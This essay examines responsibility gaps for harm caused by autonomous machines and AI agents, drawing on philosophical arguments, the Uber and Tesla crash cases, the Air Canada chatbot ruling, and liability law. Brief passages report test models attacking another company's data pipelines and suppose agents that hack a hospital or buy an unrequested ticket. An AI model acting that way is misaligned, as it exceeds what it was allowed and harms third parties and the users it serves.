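Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. The comparison separates autonomy from unpredictability, because sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill someone than dropping a bomb from a great height, even though the child could still choose otherwise.

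The argument also rests on the moral premise that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Without this, Sparrow says, an army treats its enemies like vermin. He accepts that accidents are unavoidable, but considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help for a time, but Sparrow expects armies to abandon the requirement because combat will become too fast for people and an enemy can attack the communications link.

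Sparrow's conclusion concerns machines that are autonomous enough to excuse their commanders but not developed enough to deserve blame themselves. He did not apply it to the weapons of 2007, which he regarded as similar to other long-range weapons. The comparison with child soldiers supports the conclusion less than it seems to. If a commander armed children and they killed people, many people would blame the commander even though the children made their own choices.

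### What makers can foresee

The second premise is most plausible as a claim about details. Nobody could have predicted that this dog would run into this child. But blame rarely requires such precise foresight. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even without knowing which child would step into the road.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 robot dogs, and trials suggest that each has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a child in a given year. The company should then expect about ten injuries a year. If a $2 soft bumper would prevent eight of them, leaving it off would save the company $200,000 but would result in eight more injured children a year. The company would be to blame for those injuries, even though it couldn't predict which dogs would cause them.

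Matthias rejects the appeal to statistics because, even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't occur. That is true, but the knowledge condition doesn't require a guarantee. He also accepts in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers. This is a large concession, because it means a manufacturer can be at fault without being able to predict what any one elevator will do.

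The company should still expect two injuries a year after fitting the bumper. If no reasonable precaution would prevent them and the dogs are useful enough to justify the risk, it seems unfair to blame the company. The argument for a responsibility gap has to rely on cases like these.

### Blame for switching the machine on

Another objection is that the commander had control earlier. Sparrow's commander may not have controlled which target the weapon selected, but did choose to activate it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that this choice satisfies the control condition, and that today the commander can be an object of moral blame. Unpredictability can't create a gap by itself either, as an example from Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) shows. If someone uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising program, knowing that they can't predict or control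 it, they are responsible for the harm.

Switching on a learning machine isn't enough to make someone responsible for the harm it causes. A parent who switches on a well-tested toy makes a choice, as does anyone who starts a car, but that choice deserves blame only if the person knew, or should have known, that the risk was unreasonable.

Königs questions whether a machine's autonomy creates a responsibility gap. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can't control or predict, without trying to reduce the risks, is plainly to blame if it injures bystanders. A gap can therefore arise only where people take due care and intend no harm. But careful people are usually blameless when an ordinary machine goes wrong, too. Defenders of the gap need to find conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to do harm, but is blameless because the machine is autonomous.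 Königs finds that they haven't specified any such conduct.

Sparrow's case suggests a possible reply. When a human pilot bombs surrendering soldiers, the blame belongs mainly to the pilot. If a machine replaces the pilot, the commander may be just as careful as before, but no person chose to kill. Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a gap captures this because it depends on whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on the details one imagines, since a human pilot might also have had an excuse. That is a problem for a general definition but less of one for this bombing, because Sparrow stipulates that the attack was deliberate and the reasons were bad.

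### Machines as subordinates

Nyholm denies that today's machines act independently enough to displace human responsibility. In one of his examples, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so the adult is responsible. Similarly, people choose a self-driving car's destination, set the rules it follows, and can stop it or update its software. Nyholm calls this collaborative agency. A military robot might leave a real gap if it appeared out of thin air and joined a battle, but not if officers and engineers put it there.

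Nyholm thinks the harder problem is deciding which people are most responsible. He suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and professional roles matter as well.

The bank robbery is an easy case because the adult intended the crime. If the child had shot a passer-by on the way home without being told to, we would have to ask whether the adult should have expected it. Nyholm's questions help identify who ought to have taken care, but they don't show that this person failed to. They are also less useful where supervision is only nominal, as when a person has half a second to overrule a machine. Nyholm accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots altogether.

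### Whether a gap would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that the technology creates a gap. Danaher (2022) summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace a harm to people, they can be responsible for it and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then nobody ought to be blamed and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. The second half of this argument shares Matthias's conclusion that some harms leave nobody to blame, and differs only on whether that is a gap.

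Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that such cases are familiar. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept this if engineers have kept the risk as low as feasible, both in total and for each person exposed to it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that it is still unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as people do for bridges. The robot dog's manufacturer could compare the cost of a bumper with the injuries it prevents only because the example supplied the probabilities.

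Königs also argues that gaps, if they exist, are not very worrying, and rejects the concern that they would encourage harmful behaviour. The case of the negligent engineer partly supports this, since careless people can still be blamed and so have a reason to take care. But this assumes that others can find out who was careless. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Part of this disagreement is about the word "gap". Königs defines it as an absence of responsibility due to a machine's autonomy, whether or not anyone wants a culprit, while Champagne takes it to mean that something is wrong.

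*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the dispute over responsibility gaps to an older one about the significance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The connection seems right for Tigard and Matthias, who could agree on every fact about the robot dog and still disagree about whether the parents' unmet wish to blame someone is a moral problem.

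Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may feel that either choice leaves a moral stain. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by choosing and living with the result. Passing it to a machine could spare another person that burden, but only if we accept that nobody will be responsible for the choice in the usual way. Danaher limits this claim to some cases and grants that some systems make the burden heavier. A hospital that gives a machine a rule for such cases still makes part of the choice, because somebody has to approve the rule.

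### Too many people to answer

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* considers the duty to answer for a harm instead of blame for it, and finds too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with the driver. Kiener proposes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. The driver's answer may be only that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. Unlike strict liability in law, this duty doesn't expose a careful person to punishment.

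Many people can meet both conditions at once. Suppose Carol writes software that speeds up a car whenever the road looks clear, and it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan must answer for the whole crash, since each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If Carol's software had only been a faulty backup that never ran, she would have had nothing to answer for.

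Most philosophers don't accept that people must answer for harms that don't reflect their judgment. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the driver has no reason to change how he drives. Kiener's account explains why the driver owes the parents more than a witness does. But it doesn't resolve the argument about blame, because Carol and Dan could both answer fully and still be faultless.

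Even if moral philosophy has identified who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, nobody may be able to find them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent can keep operating after its owner dies, or under owners who hide behind anonymous shell companies.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that several different failures share the name "responsibility gap".

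| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify decisions to the public | A welfare agency whose private contractor won't disclose why its software failed |
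| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern |

The first three concern past events, and the last concerns future ones. Gaps can also arise without machine learning. Government departments and large companies spread decisions among so many people that it can be hard to blame anyone, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Welfare software that follows fixed rules can make this worse, because it moves discretion from case officers to programmers, whom applicants can't meet.

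The distinctions also show how much each reply achieves. Kiener's lorry driver can explain why he acted, but the doctor may be able to say only that the system is usually right. Research that makes networks easier to interpret could help the doctor without making a secretive contractor more open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that a single technical or legal remedy will work. They recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it follows the relevant human reasons and suits human abilities.

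*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) is more pessimistic. It sets out to prove that accountability is impossible for groups of people and AI agents under formally specified conditions. Someone who accepts the proof can still dispute those conditions. Kiener, for instance, could accept the theorem but deny that the duty to answer has to meet the paper's definition of accountability.

### Whether the machine can deserve blame

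If the robot dog itself could deserve blame, there would be no gap. Some authors rule this out from the start. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible agents.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. They define an agent as something that interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A robot dog can qualify, and because Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, people can hold it accountable by modifying it or taking it out of use, without supposing that it meant any harm.

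Deborah Johnson disagrees with Floridi and Sanders in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argues that moral action starts with mental states, including an intention to act, and that computers have none. Computers still matter morally because designers build purposes into them, but their behavior is part of what their designers and users do. The two views differ less than they seem to, since both allow for modifying the dog and neither gives the parents a reason to resent it. So even if Floridi and Sanders are right, their kind of moral agency doesn't fill the gap in blame that Matthias identified.

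Christian List's comparison with corporations is a more serious challenge to the third premise. People blame companies for decisions that no single employee made, although a company has no feelings of its own. According to Danaher, List holds that it may be plausible to give some AI systems a similar form of moral and legal responsibility. Sparrow's requirement that an agent be able to suffer would seem to excuse companies too, which suggests that it is too strict. However, a company contains people who feel the effects of a fine and can change how the company makes decisions, whereas a fine on a robot dog would affect only whoever paid it.

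Being a rational agent in the AI sense doesn't settle whether a machine is morally responsible, because somebody else can supply the performance measure. If a robot dog's measure counts only battery life, galloping is rational when it saves power. To be rational in this sense, the dog doesn't need to represent a child as someone it could wrong, or to understand a complaint.

Nyholm distinguishes several levels of agency. A basic agent pursues goals using representations of its surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, in some cases under a supervisor who can stop them. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. In Nyholm's view, a self-driving car can act under supervision, as a small child does, but it can't discuss its reasons.

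Better moral reasoning would not automatically close this gap. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) apply bounded rationality to ethics. They measure how much of the moral world an agent represents and how far ahead it traces the consequences of its actions. Moral regret is the expected loss from having to simplify both. A robot dog that represented children as well as carpets might have less moral regret and cause fewer injuries, but this alone wouldn't make it fair to blame the dog for the injuries it still caused.

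Language models are a harder case than cars because they can discuss their reasons. When someone criticises an answer, a model can defend it, apologise or produce another. But a model may change its answer without a good reason. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, models that had to keep thinking sometimes abandoned correct answers. A better test would be whether a model accepts good objections, rejects bad ones and acts accordingly on later tasks. A model that passed would come close to Nyholm's description of a responsible agent, but Johnson would still ask whether it had intentions, and Sparrow whether it could suffer.

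## Designers, operators and users as bearers of responsibility

If today's machines can't deserve blame, responsibility for the harm they do must rest with people or with nobody. The candidates are the designers who build or train a system, the operators who deploy or supervise it, and the users who give it tasks or rely on its results. These roles often overlap. A private motorist who switches on a driver-assistance system is both its user and its supervisor, and some companies operate the systems they design. Srinivasan (2026) notes that debates about liability usually assume a simple chain, in which a developer builds the system, another company deploys it and a user directs it.

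### Designers and the problem of many hands

Designers choose the objective, the training and the safeguards, so a misspecified objective is primarily their mistake. They are also in the best position to notice a pattern of accidents. The manufacturer of a robot dog, for example, can collect reports from 100,000 homes and correct every dog with a single update, while a family with one dog may see only one accident. An article in Lawfare argues that AI is so opaque and complex that hardly anyone except its developers can find or fix its defects.

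The main difficulty is that "the designer" is usually many people. Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* treats this problem of many hands as one of the main obstacles to holding anyone accountable for computer failures. One of its examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Everyone involved could point to somebody else's mistake. Programmers had left errors in the software, engineers had removed the hardware locks that prevented overdoses in earlier models, the manufacturer was slow to believe reports from hospitals, and hospital staff had become used to dismissing obscure error messages.

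To hold people accountable for software, Nissenbaum recommended clear standards of care for those who write it, and liability without proof of carelessness for those who sell defective software to consumers. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from compensation, because a company can pay a victim without explaining what went wrong.

The problem of many hands is a good reason not to blame an individual engineer for everything a system does. It is a weaker excuse for a company, which decides how to divide the work and can record who approved what. The problem is harder to deal with when the work is split among several companies. One may train a language model, another may adapt it, and a third may connect it to customers' bank accounts.

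The designer of a general-purpose model can't know every task that people will give it, just as a knife-maker can't know what each customer will cut. But software, unlike a knife, can send data about its use back to its designer, and a designer who receives evidence of regular misuse can no longer claim not to know about it.

### Operators and the moral crumple zone

Operators decide where and when a system runs, and they can often see a problem developing and stop it. This makes them natural candidates for blame, but they may be blamed too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this risk. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology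 and the company behind it.

The best-known test of this idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber safety driver, was behind the wheel. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

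Several of Uber's decisions made this worse. Its engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings. They had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever their system was driving. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but Vasquez was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash, and the car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before it.

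The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, although people's attention is known to drift when they watch a machine that rarely fails. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

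Elish's term describes this outcome better than it describes what Vasquez did. Someone watching the road would have had a reasonable chance of braking in time, so she was not powerless, and it was fair to blame her for looking at her phone. It is harder to justify that she alone has a criminal record, when other people had switched off the emergency braking and removed the second crew member.

Operators have a stronger defence when the machine is too fast for them. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that AI agents can act before a person has time to intervene. They also argue that companies call systems "autonomous" even when people, such as junior operators on short contracts, constantly correct them, and that these workers can then face liability for the system's failures. In their view, calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from human decisions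 about training, permissions and deployment. A company that adds a human supervisor should therefore have to show that this person has enough time, information and authority to prevent harm.

### The Benavides verdict

A private driver who uses a driver-assistance system sets its task, gains from it and is supposed to supervise it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 mph instead of the 45 mph Autopilot would have kept to on that road. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

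The evidence against McGee was strong. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking, and later accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's. Both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

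There was also substantial evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. According to the manual, the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, but the software let drivers use it on this one. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla therefore can't fully rely on the excuse that designers don't see how people use their products.

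Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom said that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims about design and warnings go to trial. One theory was that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed to handle (Marquette Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Another was that the car did too little to check that they were paying attention.

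In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. In July, while the appeal was pending, Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

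Business groups make the fullest argument for Tesla's side. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It holds that manufacturers don't have to make products foolproof, and that punishing one for leaving out extra safety features will discourage others from introducing any. Some of those features also have drawbacks. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

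This is a reasonable defence of the braking system. It is less convincing as a defence of letting drivers use Autopilot on such roads, since Tesla advised against this in its own manual and, according to the court order, several other manufacturers had considered it necessary to restrict where such systems work. Causation is the harder issue, because the victims' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The case against Tesla therefore depends on whether McGee would have been more careful if he had trusted the car less, which nobody can observe.

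The verdict also shows how much a legal award can depend on who was hurt. Most people who have died in crashes involving Autopilot were the drivers. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Under those rules, the same design could have cost Tesla nothing, instead of $243 million, if McGee had died rather than a bystander.

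### Users who can't inspect the system

The case for holding users responsible is that they choose to use the machine and gain from it. The Lawfare article gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing exactly how often it is wrong. Blaming only the developer would make little sense there, and a user who knows the danger can take more care to avoid liability. However, many users know much less than this doctor and can't examine a model's training or test it thousands of times.

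In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot had linked to another page on the site, which said the airline did not give refunds after travel. When Moffatt claimed his money, Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024 that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars,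 including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies to any business that answers customers through an automated system.

A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves. Neither ruling means that users never have to check. A person who bets their savings on a chatbot's advice has been careless, even if the company is also at fault. But a company that offers a machine as a source of answers can't reasonably expect every user to treat it as unreliable.

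A passenger in one of Waymo's driverless cars has even less to answer for, because the passenger only chooses a destination. Waymo both designs the driving system and operates the cars, so there is no separate designer or operator to blame. Even so, when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the manufacturer instead. Having one company in both roles makes it easier to decide who should pay, but the problem of many hands remains inside the company.

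### How the law divides the burden

Courts can often decide who pays without deciding who deserves blame. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to compare air fares, but it buys a nonrefundable $3,000 ticket that the user can't use. One company trained the model, and another runs the shopping service.

Someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

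B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the agent makes this mistake once in 100,000 requests, the expected loss is $3,000 / 100,000, or 3 cents per request. If a screen that asks the user to confirm each purchase would prevent the mistake and cost the service one cent per request in lost sales, leaving it out would be negligent. If the screen cost five cents, omitting it would not be negligent by this formula, and the user might have to bear the loss.

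Negligence resembles moral blame because both depend on what someone should have done, but they differ in some cases. A service that did its best can be negligent if its best fell short of reasonable care. A reckless service that happens to harm nobody pays no damages, though it may deserve as much blame as an equally reckless one that causes harm. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the user might have to rely on the contract with the service.

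Strict product liability requires a defective product but not carelessness. The Chamber's brief sets out the two tests for a defect that Florida's courts use. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. The second test is close to negligence, since both involve weighing a precaution against a risk.

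The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. When assessing whether a product is defective, the court also considers its ability to learn after release. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just because the machine learned the harmful behaviour by itself, as Matthias's robot dog learned to gallop. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It would help a user injured because an agent bought the wrong medicine, but not the user with the useless ticket.

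The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for losses that product liability does not cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Without the directive, each country's own law governs fault-based claims.

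In agency law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal, and can bind that person when acting within its authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz writes in *Agentic AI Part II* that a consumer's position will probably depend on how much authority the consumer actually gave, whether the setup made it reasonable for others to rely on the agent, and what confirmations the system included. For example, a consumer who asks an AI shopping agent to compare fares has not given it permission to buy a ticket. But if the consumer had saved a payment card and allowed the agent to make purchases, the airline could argue that it was entitled to trust the order. If that argument succeeded, the consumer would have to pay the airline and try to recover the money from the shopping service.

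Courts are unlikely to treat the software itself as an independent legal actor, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises the firm's analysis. They may treat its vendor as one. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. The authority a user can give an AI agent is also limited. In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts, even with the users' permission, because Amazon had not agreed. The case has since gone to an appeals court.

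Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to another person's fault. Victims also still have to prove negligence or a defect, so a developer who took reasonable care is no worse off than before.

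### The argument over developers in 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts doubt whether current law makes creators liable. The main American hacking statute, for instance, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing internally had attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports.

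Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that liability could restrain such agents if the law changed. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also found that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

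The suspected gap is clearest when the developer was careful. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers although its developer took every reasonable precaution. The hacking statute doesn't apply because the developer intended no crime, and the developer wasn't negligent either. Unless a court finds the model defective, the hospital bears the loss.

Two proposals in Congress differ on this case. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so the careful developer would still owe nothing. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. A third proposal, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, would apply product liability to AI systems and let private parties and attorneys general sue their developers.

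The main argument for Trahan's approach is that even careful developers decide how widely to release a risky system. If they pay only for harm caused by carelessness, they have no financial reason to consider the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution. The robot dog's manufacturer, for example, would still expect two injuries a year after fitting a soft bumper. If it had to pay for those injuries, the dog's price would include their cost. If the dog then became too expensive to sell, that would suggest its benefits didn't justify the injuries. This argument assumes that the price reflects most of the benefits. If a product also protects people who don't buy it, as safer cars do, making the manufacturer pay for all the harm can keep a worthwhile product off the market. This is the more persuasive version of the Chamber's warning about innovation.

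Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes that AI needs special treatment, arguing that it is less disruptive to liability law than people assume. The cases so far give this view some support. Moffatt won under ordinary negligence law, and the jury in Miami needed only ordinary product liability law. But both cases involved an identifiable failure by the company. Neither involved harm that occurred despite reasonable care, which is where Weil and the drafters of the new bills expect problems.

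### Four ways to share responsibility

The proposals for sharing responsibility use different principles, and the $3,000 ticket shows how far apart they can be.

One way to divide responsibility is by control, with the largest share going to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. *AI Agents & Liability*, a 2024 paper, takes a similar approach, examining who is best able to prevent harms and what a reasonable duty of care requires. In the ticket example, the shopping service would bear most of the loss because it could have added the confirmation screen. The model's developer would share the loss if it knew that the model tended to buy things without being asked but didn't warn the service. The user would share it only if they had ignored a clear warning.

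Control is the principle closest to moral blame, and it gives the right people a reason to take care. But applying it requires someone to reconstruct what happened. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that divide a task among thousands of subagents, after which no person can easily retrace the decisions. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make actions traceable.

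Another principle is that those who profit from an activity should bear its losses. Applying it doesn't require tracing the mistake, but it does require deciding which benefit to count. The airline gained most from this purchase because it has the $3,000, but it did nothing wrong. If the relevant benefit is the profit from running shopping agents in general, the service and the developer should pay in proportion to what they earn. If the service keeps 90 cents of each dollar they earn together, it would pay $2,700 and the developer $300, even if the fault lay entirely in the model. A strict version of the principle would also charge users something for the time they save.

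A third principle assigns the loss to whoever can best insure against it. At one mistake per 100,000 requests, a service that handles ten million requests a year should expect 100 such mistakes, costing $300,000 in total. It can cover this by charging three cents more per request, while a single user may struggle to find $3,000. The service would therefore pay, whoever was at fault. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018 applies a similar idea to self-driving cars. The insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

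Insurance can compensate victims quickly, but it can weaken the incentive to take care unless premiums depend on an operator's safety record. It also works best when accidents are independent, as those caused by human drivers generally are, but one faulty update can affect every copy of an agent at once. If an update raised the rate of unwanted purchases to one in 1,000 for a year, the service would face 10,000 claims and a bill of $30 million instead of $300,000.

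Finally, someone can accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability when its cars were driving themselves. That year, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. If the shopping service had promised to refund any purchase that a user didn't request, it would owe the user $3,000 without anyone needing to examine the model.

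Such a promise is clear and cheap to enforce, but its value depends on its terms. A service with more bargaining power than its customers might instead make them accept responsibility, in its conditions, for everything the agent buys. The law firm also notes that a contract dividing liability between vendors and businesses doesn't bind consumers or regulators. A promise to pay also doesn't make someone blameworthy. An officer who agreed to answer for a weapon and then took every precaution would owe an explanation and perhaps a resignation, but it would still be unfair to call the officer a murderer.

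| Principle | Who bears the $3,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The service, for leaving out the confirmation screen | Somebody has to trace the cause |
| Benefit | The service and the developer, in proportion to earnings | It is unclear which benefit counts |
| Ability to insure | The service, which adds the cost to its prices | One fault can cause many losses at once |
| Acceptance in advance | Whoever promised to pay | The stronger party may write the terms |

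Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues classify AI systems by both control and level of risk, borrowing from medieval English law on animals. Farrar reports that they compare a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, and a high-risk one to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner to hold liable. Ownerless systems are foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high. The shopping agent is a Pomeranian, so the company behind it has to correct the mistake and compensate the user. The comparison works well for deciding who pays when there is an owner. When a high-risk system has no owner, dividing responsibility cannot help the victim, and the remaining option is to prevent people from creating or releasing such systems.

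The principles can also apply at different stages. The user could recover the $3,000 from the service at once, because the service is easy to find and can insure itself. The service could then claim against the developer if it could show from the records that the model was at fault. The user would get the money without waiting for an investigation, and the developer would still have a reason to fix the model. This arrangement would work less well if the service were a small company with no insurance, or if its contract with the developer ruled out such claims.
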